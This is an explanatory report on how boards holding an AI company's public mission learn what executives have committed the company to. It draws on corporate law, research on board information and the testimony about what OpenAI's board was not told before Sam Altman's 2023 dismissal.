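# How boards that hold a company's mission learn what its executives have committed it to

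## Who holds the mission and who signs the contracts

Some companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) answer to a board whose legal duty is to a public mission, such as making sure the technology benefits humanity. This *mission board* may be the board of a nonprofit that controls the company, or a trust that elects the company's directors. Its members usually have other jobs and meet several times a year. The *operating company* employs the staff, builds the product and signs the contracts. Its executives negotiate all year with cloud providers, chip makers, governments and investors, and their agreements can narrow the mission board's later choices.

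In a fictional example, the chief executive of an AI company signs a five-year contract to rent $40 billion of computing capacity, and the mission board reads about it in a newspaper the next morning. To meet the payments, the company has to sell much more of its product every year, and for that it needs new models on a steady schedule. Eighteen months later, the board wants to hold back a model for three more months of safety testing. It has the legal power to do so, but a delay would leave the company short of money to pay its supplier, so the chief executive partly made the board's decision when he signed the contract.

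Published accounts of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, only partly show how its board learned of executives' commitments. UNN's *OpenAI signed multi-year deals with Nvidia and Oracle for $1.5 trillion*, which relays the Financial Times, reports that chief executive Sam Altman and a small circle of executives concluded the company's huge chip and cloud deals with almost no outside advisers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Data Center Plans in Question After Revenue Miss* relays an April 2026 Wall Street Journal report that directors later questioned Altman's pursuit of more computing power as business slowed. Altman and the company's finance chief replied that they fully agreed on buying as much of it as they could. Neither report says the board was unaware of the deals when Altman made them. In one early case, he did ask first. Court filings reviewed by the technology news site GeekWire include an August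 2016 email in which Altman told Elon Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair, that he had negotiated $50 million of computing from Microsoft, and asked whether Musk minded leaving Amazon.

### Directors, officers and their duties

The law divides the people who act for a corporation into directors and officers. Directors sit on the board, choose the chief executive and oversee the business. Officers, such as the chief executive and the head of finance, run it from day to day. One person can be both, as Altman is. A corporation that controls another is called the parent, and the one it controls is its subsidiary. Each has its own board, even if the same people sit on both.

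A nonprofit corporation has no owners. It may earn money, and may own a very profitable business, but it has to spend the proceeds on its purpose. The directors of an ordinary business corporation work for the benefit of its stockholders. A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside the stockholders' interests. They have a lot of discretion in how they do this, and a director who gives commercial interests the greater weight in a particular decision has usually broken no law.

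Directors and officers owe *fiduciary duties*, the obligations of anyone who looks after something on behalf of others. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and be attentive, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the organization's interests ahead of their own. At a nonprofit, both duties serve the mission. The law professors Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) argue in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that even the most carefully designed structure is worthless unless directors fulfill these duties.

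Directors can hardly fulfill their duties without facts, which come mostly from the officers. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, described the usual division of labor at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. According to Piedmont Exedra, he testified that a nonprofit's board oversees the people who manage the organization, and that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among its most important tasks. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer, but this point is conventional doctrine. It is also practical, because a large company signs thousands of contracts, and part-time directors who tried to read them all would do the managers' work badly and have no time for their own.

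The drawback is that directors judge executives largely on information that those executives select. Management proposes most of the agenda, writes the summaries and decides how early to tell the board about a negotiation. Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2018 to 2023, testified at the same trial that the structure needed the organization's leaders to keep the board informed.

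Investors in start-ups bargain for protection against this problem. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that venture capital firms typically insist on board seats, and that their preferred shares often carry a veto over major corporate actions. These firms also have their own money at risk, which gives them good reason to read the company's documents closely. The public, which a mission board is meant to benefit, cannot bargain for such protections.

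### How firmly a commitment binds

For a mission board, a *commitment* is anything executives do that binds the company or makes it harder to refuse later. OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft include examples of nearly every kind. Many come from the exhibits that GeekWire read, which are a partial record because Musk's side selected them to support his case.

A signed contract is the most binding kind of commitment, because a court will enforce it or award damages if a party breaks it. Fortune reported that in October 2025 OpenAI contracted to buy an additional $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

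An exclusive license is also a contract, but it prevents the company from offering the same thing to anyone else. In 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in return for exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial license to OpenAI's technology. When OpenAI later announced that it would sell its AI to businesses through Amazon, the plan conflicted with Microsoft's exclusive right to sell that technology to cloud customers. Holmes and Muppidi recount the dispute in *How Nadella and Altman Averted a Legal War Over AWS*. A license can also reserve something for the mission, though a later negotiation can give it away. Microsoft's commercial rights were to lapse if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. The October 2025 agreement extended Microsoft's access to cover AGI models through 2032. The lapse clause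 itself appeared to end on 27 April 2026, as Willison (2026) noted that day in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

A company that grants an investor a consent right promises not to act without that investor's agreement. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire reviewed, lists "Major Decisions" that needed approval from a majority of the limited partners (the outside investors), weighted by how much each had contributed, including changes to the company's structure and any merger or dissolution. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, so it held a veto. Six years later, that veto covered OpenAI's plan to become a public benefit corporation (PBC), as a Microsoft executive confirmed in testimony. The board responsible for OpenAI's mission could not restructure the company without Microsoft's consent, even though Microsoft had no seat on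 the board.

Letters of intent are weaker. They record a deal that both sides expect to make, and most include a statement that neither side has to complete it. In 2019 OpenAI signed a nonbinding agreement to spend $51 million on chips from Rain AI, a start-up in which Altman had personally invested, according to WIRED reporting relayed by OODA Loop. Even a letter labeled "nonbinding" often contains some binding clauses, on confidentiality or on not negotiating with rivals. Courts in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, can also award damages against a party that breaks an express promise to negotiate in good faith. A director therefore has to see the text of a letter to know what it commits the company to.

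A launch date promised to a partner may have no legal force. In mid-January 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman said he hoped to be ready by the end of the month but could be flexible, and asked whether Nadella had a preference. Nadella replied that sooner was best. The paid version came out on 1 February. That date mattered little for safety, but if the two men had been discussing a more capable model, the same few texts would have led Microsoft to expect a release date that OpenAI might have had to miss because of a safety review.

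Informal assurances are the loosest kind of commitment. While negotiating a new investment in February 2021, Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet", the outline of terms then under discussion. In 2022, according to the deposition of Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, the goal that people inside the company cited most often was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's leaders considered that revenue necessary to justify their next investment, of up to $10 billion. OpenAI enlarged its sales operation in response. Nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI had a contractual duty to reach the target, but it still shaped a year's work. A mission board therefore needs to hear about more than legally binding commitments, since a search of the company's signed contracts would not have turned up the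 revenue target or Altman's message to Microsoft.

### Why a deal can bind a company whose board never saw it

An executive who signs for a company needs authority to do so, and American law recognizes two main kinds. *Actual authority* is power the company has given the executive, through a board resolution, a rule letting the chief executive sign contracts up to a certain sum, or appointment to a job that naturally carries that power. *Apparent authority* protects outsiders. If the company's own conduct leads a supplier reasonably to believe that an executive may sign, the contract binds the company even if an internal rule forbade it. Giving someone the title of chief executive strongly supports that belief.

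In the fictional example, suppose the board had adopted a rule requiring its approval for any contract above $1 billion, and the supplier didn't know about it. The chief executive would have had no actual authority to sign for $40 billion. The supplier could still argue that the contract binds the company because chief executives of AI companies routinely rent computing capacity. If a court agreed, the company would have to pay for the servers or settle, though the board could dismiss the chief executive or the company could sue him. Even if the supplier's argument was weak, a company that learned of the contract and kept using the servers without objecting might have approved it after the fact, which lawyers call ratification.

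Apparent authority fails where the outsider knew of a restriction on the executive's authority or had good reason to suspect one, and the more unusual the transaction, the more a court expects the outsider to check. Nobody can reasonably assume, for example, that a chief executive may sell the whole company alone. Very large compute deals are harder to classify, because renting servers is routine for an AI developer but the sums can be enormous. An opinion column in ThePrint put Altman's planned rentals from Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon at more than $600 billion, and a supplier's lawyers would normally want proof of board approval for far smaller deals. That proof comes from the board of the company that signs, so a mission board one level up may see nothing.

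The doctrine is useful because if a board could cancel any contract by pointing to a private rule, suppliers would charge more or stay away, and a mission that depends on expensive computing would suffer too. For a mission board, this means that a limit on executives' power works best before a contract is signed, and that it holds against outsiders only if they know or ought to know about it.

### OpenAI before and after October 2025

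OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz describe the resulting structure. The nonprofit's board controlled a small company that served as general partner, the partner with the power to manage, of a for-profit partnership. That company also managed another subsidiary, in which Microsoft held a minority stake. Investors accepted a cap on their returns and agreed that the charitable purposes would govern the business. On paper, the mission board could decide anything the company could. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Fan and Nguyen report that nearly 670 of some 700 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days.

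On 28 October 2025, a recapitalization replaced this structure, exchanging the old ownership interests for new ones and removing the cap on returns. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, with the same mission. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the business at closing, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%.

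The Foundation controls the PBC through its *Class N stock*, which gives it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. This stock is separate from its 26% equity stake, so the Foundation could sell that whole stake and still choose the board, as Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by the advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain.

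California's attorney general, who supervises charities that hold assets in the state, set out his terms for not opposing the change in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) (MOU), an agreement of 27 October 2025. Among other terms, the MOU lists actions that the PBC may not take without the Foundation's written approval. Delaware's attorney general set parallel conditions. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records that one of them requires at least two Foundation directors to be off the PBC's board within a year. By October 2026 the Foundation had eleven directors, and the critical *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) counted nine who also sat on the PBC's board.

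The MOU also preserves the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can require safety measures and can halt a model's release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security issues the PBC's directors must consider only the mission; on everything else they weigh it against other interests, as in any PBC. The boundary between the two therefore matters, and Bracy objects that the company's articles of incorporation leave "safety and security decisions" undefined. A contract for computing capacity looks like ordinary business when an executive signs it, but it may bear on safety later if the SSC is considering a delay that the company can no longer afford.

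Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is also a PBC but has no nonprofit parent. Its mission board is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold special shares that let them elect directors.

Both companies thus give their mission boards a say over who directs the business, but this doesn't ensure that the boards know what the business has promised. Such a board needs a way to get reliable information about commitments while there is still time to change them. It also needs a way to keep the decisions that bear on safety, since it cannot approve every contract and would probably do harm if it tried. The directors in the fictional example needed both. If someone had shown them the $40 billion contract a week before signature, but they had no right to refuse it, they could only have asked the chief executive to reconsider.

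## Why executives tell boards less than boards need

In the fictional example, nobody told the directors about the $40 billion contract before the chief executive signed it. But directors can be almost as badly informed at a company that follows its own procedures, because some information is lost at each step between the first conversation about a deal and the paper that reaches the board.

### From first conversation to board paper

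Suppose the chief executive had meant to bring the contract to the board. He first discusses it with a supplier over dinner in January. He has several such conversations a month and most lead nowhere, so it would be odd to report this one. In February his staff compare three suppliers on price and drop two, including one that charges more but would let the company postpone payments. A board that might want to delay a model would value that offer most, but nobody thinks to mention it to the directors.

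Boards also miss information because their agendas close weeks before they meet. *Board Overload* (Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo, 2026) reports that the typical board of a large American company meets eight times a year, or every six or seven weeks. Governance Intelligence's *Directors are drowning in board papers but governance teams are fighting back* (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of organizations set the agenda at least four weeks ahead, and 30% at least six weeks ahead. The corporate secretary, who organizes the board's business, prepares the agenda at 59% of the organizations surveyed, but can list only what executives have mentioned. In the example, the board meets in early April and the agenda closes in early March. The chief executive still isn't sure then that the deal will happen, so he lists it as an "infrastructure update".

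In late March the supplier offers a discount for a quick answer. The chief executive signs a letter of intent and pays a deposit, and the other suppliers sell their capacity elsewhere. The finance team condenses a long draft contract into four pages on price, capacity and delivery dates. The clause that requires the company to pay even if it doesn't use the servers goes into an appendix. In April the directors see one proposal, among papers that can run from 300 to more than 500 pages for a round of board and committee meetings, according to Governance Intelligence's report. They can still refuse it, but they would lose the deposit and several months of computing.

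Nobody in this story acted in bad faith, and directors themselves ask for some of the cuts to board papers. In the previous two years, directors had told half of the organizations in the survey that board papers were too long, and 43% that they were too detailed. Shapira and colleagues, who interviewed board members, conclude that overloaded directors fall back on mental shortcuts and lose motivation to learn about unfamiliar subjects. They think a board's scarcest resource is the time it can spend thinking about something together, so they want regulators to consider rolling back rules that require boards to deal with particular issues.

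This is a good argument against sending a mission board every contract, but a weaker one against sending a short list of terms that could affect the mission, such as minimum payments, exclusivity and promised release dates. Someone still has to pick out those terms, and a finance team that has never dealt with a safety delay may not recognize them.

### What board minutes record

Researchers rarely see what happens in boardrooms, but for *What do boards really do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) obtained the minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a substantial stake. The minutes recorded what each person said at 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, and covered a year at each company between 2007 and 2009. Schwartz-Ziv coded every issue by hand, noting whether directors were shown alternatives, asked for more information or departed from the chief executive's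 proposal.

Directors were given only one option on 99% of the issues they discussed. They asked for further information or an update on 8% of issues, and disagreed with the chief executive 2.5% of the time. But in 63% of meetings they asked for information, took an initiative of their own, or voted differently from what the chief executive wanted.

The fuller working paper, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), *What do Boards Really Do?*, reports that the directors asked questions and took initiatives most often on audits, purchasing and personnel. On business issues, they rejected all or part of a proposal only 1% of the time. One board spent two meetings examining which employees should get a company car, and wrote a new policy. At another company, which had to replace a major strategic partner, the chief executive regularly told the board whom he was negotiating with, then chose the new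 partner himself and announced the choice as an update. Nobody asked the directors to decide anything until two meetings later, when he asked them to approve the legal papers.

The low rate of opposition doesn't prove that boards approve whatever they get. Chief executives may drop proposals they expect to fail, and Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that directors often disagreed during discussion and then voted together. But directors could also back down. Two boards wanted large cuts to their chief executives' proposed budgets. One made its chief executive draw up a new version. The other approved the original budget after its chief executive said he regarded the intervention as close to a vote of no confidence.

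The working paper also describes a chief executive who withheld bad news. He was good at launching projects but poor at daily operations, and as the operational figures worsened he stopped reporting them to the board. Many months passed before the directors agreed that he was the wrong person for the job. These directors could have noticed when the reports stopped, because they had received the figures before. A mission board that has never received a list of pending deals wouldn't notice the lack of one.

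Asking for more information can cause little delay. When two large companies proposed costly early-retirement plans, one board accepted a single total without learning which costs were included. The other already had detailed figures but also asked who would qualify and whom the company would hire instead. It got the answers at its next meeting and then approved the plan. Waiting one meeting does little harm if the company hasn't yet promised the other side an answer.

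Eleven companies in one country are a small sample, and the minutes omit conversations outside the boardroom. Government ministers appointed the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 per meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active. This makes the sample more relevant to a mission board, since Anthropic's trustees, for example, have no money at stake either.

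### Why a stricter board may hear less

A chief executive can also have a good reason to keep a board uninformed. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira 2005, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007) models this problem mathematically. The model starts from the board's two jobs, advising the chief executive and monitoring him, both of which require his information.

The model has four stages:

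1. Shareholders choose how independent the board will be.
2. The company faces an unusual decision, such as whether to enter a new line of business. The chief executive has private information about it and decides whether to share it. With some probability, the board already has the same information.
3. The board does its own research and chooses how intensively to monitor. Monitoring here means trying to take over the decision, and more intensive monitoring is more likely to succeed.
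4. If the board succeeds, it picks the project. If not, the chief executive picks it, with the board's advice.

When the chief executive shares information, the board gives better advice but is also more likely to overrule him. He dislikes being overruled because he may prefer a different project and because he values control. A more independent board monitors him more closely, so beyond a certain degree of independence he stops sharing information. Shareholders can then do better with a friendlier board, which learns more from him because it interferes less.

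Suppose the chief executive values the board's advice on a deal at 3 and would lose 10 if the board vetoed it. If he says nothing, he gets no advice and risks no veto. If he discloses the deal and the chance of a veto is *p*, his expected gain is 3 − 10*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 30%. At a 20% chance of a veto he would gain 1 on average by disclosing, so he tells the board, but at 40% he would lose 1, so he keeps quiet. If the board became stricter to protect its mission, and this raised the chance of a veto from 20% to 40%, it would stop hearing about deals of this kind and so could not veto any of them.

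The example slightly overstates the benefit of disclosure, because it assumes that the chief executive gets useful advice even when the board vetoes the deal. In Adams and Ferreira's model, he gets advice only if he keeps control of the decision. His expected gain from disclosure is then 3(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below about 23%.

The result depends on how much the chief executive wants the advice. Members of a mission board may know a lot about ethics or public policy but little about renting data centers. If their advice is worth 1 instead of 3, the limit in the simpler version falls from 30% to 10%. The result also depends on how far his aims differ from the board's. A chief executive who shares the board's concern for safety loses less from a safety veto. If he loses 4 instead of 10, the limit rises from 30% to 75%. But a board that can dismiss him, as OpenAI's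 board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, can threaten him with more than the loss of one deal.

Adams and Ferreira's most questionable assumption is that a chief executive can withhold information from the board without penalty. The board could in principle punish him, but part-time directors may not know what information they need, so they can't tell an executive who is hiding something from one who has nothing to report. This reasoning is sound for early conversations and informal assurances, but much less so for signed contracts, which leave records.

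### When the board has its own source of facts

Suppose the board has a 50% chance of discovering the deal on its own, too late to give useful advice but in time to refuse. Silence now has an expected value of −5*p*, because the board finds out half the time and may then veto the deal. Disclosure is still worth 3 − 10*p*, so it is the better choice whenever *p* is below 60%, which is double the previous limit even though the board's attitude to the deal has not changed.

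If the chief executive also loses 5, perhaps through a smaller bonus, whenever the board catches him concealing a deal, he does better to disclose even when a veto is certain. He would lose 7 by disclosing and an average of 7.5 by keeping quiet. A contract register, a complete record of commitments that the board can read without asking executives, would make the board more likely to discover concealed deals.

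If the board discovered the deal early enough to give the same advice, a chief executive who faced no penalty would still disclose only below 30%. But his silence would do less harm, because the board would have the facts half the time anyway.

A source of facts inside the company also differs from expertise that directors bring with them. *When Are Uninformed Boards Preferable?* (Isaka, 2016) extended the model to compare a board that brings additional private information with one that considers only what people inside the company already know. In the invented example, a director who had spent twenty years buying computing capacity could give advice worth 6 instead of 3. But the director would also spot more bad deals, and if that raised the chance of a veto above 60%, the chief executive would still prefer to say nothing.

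A company can also get its chief executive to talk by having one board advise him and another monitor him, as some European countries do with their two-tier boards. Adams and Ferreira show that he can then speak freely to his advisers, because they cannot overrule him. OpenAI's formal two-board structure is a little like this, but the memberships overlap so much that executives who ask the PBC's board for advice are also informing most of the mission board. The overlap could give the Foundation more facts or make executives more guarded with both boards.

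### Outside directors and the cost of information

*Outside directors* have no job at the company, and stock-exchange rules also exclude people with other significant ties to it. They are freer to oppose the chief executive than his subordinates would be, but they know less about the company. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) tested whether this lack of knowledge matters. Studies of boards are usually hard to interpret because a company in trouble may appoint outsiders, who then look like the cause of the trouble. The paper avoided this problem by using new American rules, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, that forced some companies to add outside directors however well the companies were performing.

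They compared changes in performance between 2000 and 2005 at these companies and at others that already complied. They used stock analysts' earnings forecasts to estimate how hard it was for outsiders to learn about each company. The researchers assumed it was harder if few analysts followed the company, or if the analysts disagreed widely and made large errors.

On average, adding outside directors had no clear effect, but the results were opposite at companies that were easy to understand and those that were hard to understand. *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011) reports that in the quarter of companies that were easiest to understand, a 10% increase in the percentage of independent directors went with a 1.3% higher return on assets (profit relative to what a company owns). In the quarter that were hardest to understand, the same increase went with a 1.7% lower return on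 assets. Stock returns were 3.8% higher in the first group and 2.4% lower in the second.

An AI developer is probably among the companies that are hard to understand, because its products change quickly and it has strong reasons to keep its technical plans and contract terms secret. The study therefore suggests that appointing more independent people is not enough, and could do harm if they make confident decisions on poor information. But Tung points out that analysts' forecasts are only a rough guide to what directors can learn, because directors have much better access. A company can also become easier to understand. Tung cites a study in which Indian companies improved their accounts as foreign banks entered their markets, apparently to get better loan terms. A mission board whose consent the company needs could try to create a similar incentive by refusing to consider a deal until it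 has the documents.

A chief executive might tell friendlier directors more, but such directors have drawbacks too. Tung also describes Hwang and Kim's research on the boards of the hundred largest American companies. The chief executive's bonus was about $734,000 higher on average where a formally independent audit committee included at least one director who shared a background with him, such as a university or military service. Wintoki and Xi (2019) found that, after Sarbanes-Oxley, companies replaced insiders with outside directors who had social or similar ties to their executives. Boards that met the new legal standard of independence were therefore sometimes friendlier to executives than they appeared.

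Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009) found that boards controlled executive pay better and replaced chief executives sooner after poor results when most of their independent directors sat on at least two of the three main board committees. But the companies with these boards made worse acquisitions and had lower market values, especially if their operations were complex. Adams and Ferreira's model could explain this, since executives may have told these stricter boards less. Another possible explanation is that so much committee work left directors little time for strategy.

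### How far this applies to mission boards

None of these studies measured what a chief executive knew about each deal and how much of it he told the board, so they support Adams and Ferreira's explanation only indirectly. They also measure board performance mainly by profits, market value and executive pay. A mission board that delays a dangerous product may do worse on all of these measures and still be doing its job, so the finding that uninformed outsiders reduce profits can't show that a mission board should intervene less. But the finding does make it plausible that such a board would also misjudge safety questions if it were as poorly informed.

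The case for a friendlier board carries over least well to a board that holds a company's mission. Shareholders can accept some bad projects in exchange for better advice on the rest, because gains on one project make up for losses on another. A mission board exists partly to refuse the few commitments that could seriously damage its mission, and good advice on a hundred office leases wouldn't make up for missing one of those. It therefore has less reason than an ordinary board to be friendly and more reason to make it hard for executives to withhold information.

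Software may help directors handle the volume of paper. *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom*, from a Stanford series on corporate governance, argues that AI could narrow the gap between managers and directors by giving boards more and better information. In the survey that Governance Intelligence reported in June 2026, only 10% of organizations used AI tools to prepare or distribute board papers or to document meetings, while another 46% were exploring or testing them. Such a tool could find the payment clause that the finance team moved to an appendix, but it could identify the supplier that staff rejected in February only if it could also read the staff's own files.

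## What OpenAI's board was not told before November 2023

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, it gave almost no details of what he had failed to tell it. Four people who served on that board have since testified about it, as have Altman and other executives. The witnesses agree on many of the events but disagree about whether Altman misled anyone.

### What the trial decided

Most of the testimony comes from Musk v. Altman, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Musk accused Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. Some witnesses appeared in person, and for others the lawyers played video of depositions, sworn interviews held before the trial.

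On 18 May, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The jurors applied a three-year time limit and did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). They never reached the question of whether Microsoft had aided a breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported.

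The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether Altman deceived the board. A ruling on the merits might not have settled it either, because Musk's claims were about the charity's purpose and money, and the board's lack of information was only part of his evidence.

Nearly every witness also had something at stake. Altman was a defendant, and Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever had voted to fire him. Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, now run rival AI companies. Musk's lawyers represented Shivon Zilis, a former director who has children with Musk.

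### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner, an AI policy researcher who had joined the board the year before, testified that she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. She took it as a sign that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company.

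Zilis testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication, and that this was the first worry about Altman she raised inside OpenAI. McCauley confirmed in her deposition that it was one of the reasons the board dismissed him a year later. The outside directors were the ones left uninformed, since the other directors, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked at the company and presumably knew about the launch.

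Those directors did know about the technology. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) excerpts Toner's deposition, which mentions that the board saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. GPT-4 was more capable than the model behind the first ChatGPT, which the company offered to the public months later. The directors did not know about that release beforehand.

The argument in Altman's favor is that people at OpenAI didn't think the launch of ChatGPT was important. The company called it a "research preview" and made it free to use. It ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which outside developers could already use, and few people at the company expected it to attract millions of users within days. If Altman saw it as another small release, he had no particular reason to warn the board.

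This is a good answer to the charge that he hid the launch, but a weaker one to Toner's complaint that the board routinely went uninformed. OpenAI was also pursuing the revenue target tied to Microsoft's next investment, so even a modest public product could soon have commercial consequences. If the directors had received a simple list of planned releases, it would have included ChatGPT without any executive having to predict its success.

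In testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), Altman answered the board's complaints in general terms. He denied that the board had fired him for lying and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft shared a Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which reviewed new models before release and was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the DSB evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she didn't think this model posed a great risk. She objected because OpenAI needed reliable procedures in place before its models became more powerful.

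McCauley confirmed that Altman's failure to disclose the test was another reason for dismissing him. In the published extracts, neither woman says how the directors found out, what Altman told them afterward, or whether he knew about the test before it began. He could have failed to report it either way, but approving a test that skipped the review would be more serious than learning later that Microsoft had run one.

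The India test would have been harder for the directors to discover than the launch of ChatGPT because Microsoft ran it, and OpenAI's own release plans might not have mentioned it. The members of the Deployment Safety Board, whose review Microsoft had not waited for, were best placed to notice the test, and the directors would have needed to hear from them directly.

### Disputed statements about safety reviews

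McCauley also confirmed that the directors had lost trust in Altman partly because he had said that the DSB had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Her answer implies that his statement was wrong, though the extract doesn't show which enhancements lacked approval. ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup* reports a broader claim that Toner made in a 2024 podcast. She said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the board could not tell how well those processes worked. The DSB's records of what it had approved and when would be better evidence than either woman's memory.

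More is known about a dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that the new model did not need to go through the DSB. She checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, and found that his account differed from Altman's. To be safe, she sent the model through the review. When asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she answered "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She also called the difference between the two accounts "misalignment", which leaves some possibility that Altman had misunderstood Kwon.

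Musk's lawyer put a more serious version to David Schizer, the nonprofit expert, asking him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to Piedmont Exedra. Murati's testimony supports the assumption that Altman made the false statement but contradicts the assumption that the model had no safety review.

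Altman made the disputed statement to Murati, and nothing in these accounts shows that he repeated it to the directors. They learned of it from screenshots that Murati gave to Sutskever, who passed them on. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he had never spoken to Kwon and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, so his evidence on this episode does not independently support Murati's.

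### How the directors investigated

Senior staff had been unhappy with Altman long before the outside directors heard about it. On 30 September 2022 Murati wrote a list of complaints about his management, including constant panic and changing priorities, and apparently gave it to him directly. Toner said on the podcast that two executives began describing their experiences to the board only in the autumn of 2023, and that they had not felt comfortable doing so earlier.

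Sutskever, a board member throughout, had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says he waited because he wanted a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Adams and Ferreira argue that a chief executive may tell a friendly board more, but OpenAI's friendly board heard less from Altman's colleagues.

Toner thought Altman wanted to keep the board friendly. She testified that Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, became a more active director after seeing GPT-4. In April 2023 Altman proposed that D'Angelo leave the board because Quora's chatbot service competed with OpenAI. The directors had earlier agreed that only close involvement with a company training its own advanced models would disqualify someone, and Quora's service used other companies' models. Brockman gave a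 different reason, that D'Angelo's double role as customer and director was confusing staff. That could have been a problem, but Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse.

In the autumn, the outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence. He sent D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley a 52-page memo using a form of disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo named other people who could confirm or correct its claims, but Sutskever did not contact Kwon, Brockman, the executive Brad Lightcap or Diane Yoon, who had attended some of the meetings it described. When a lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He also didn't recall discussing with other directors whether to speak to them. He has since concluded that secondhand knowledge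 should lead to further investigation, and has called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

Four directors signed the dismissal on 16 November. Altman testified that when they told him, they said only that he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain further. He warned them that announcing the dismissal in a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

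The directors had reasons for not hearing Altman's side before they fired him. Toner said in 2024 that he could always produce a harmless-sounding explanation (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Advance warning would also have given him time to gather support. But the directors could have checked some facts without warning him, for example by asking for the DSB's approvals, and then given him a day to answer a few specific points. They did neither, so they lost their best chance to distinguish a lie from a misunderstanding, and they could not tell employees afterward that they had heard both sides.

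### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine Sam Altman's dismissal. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the full report.

According to the summary, the old board dismissed Altman quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without letting him respond. It had the discretion to do so, but his conduct "did not mandate removal". WilmerHale attributed the decision to a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or statements to investors, customers or business partners.

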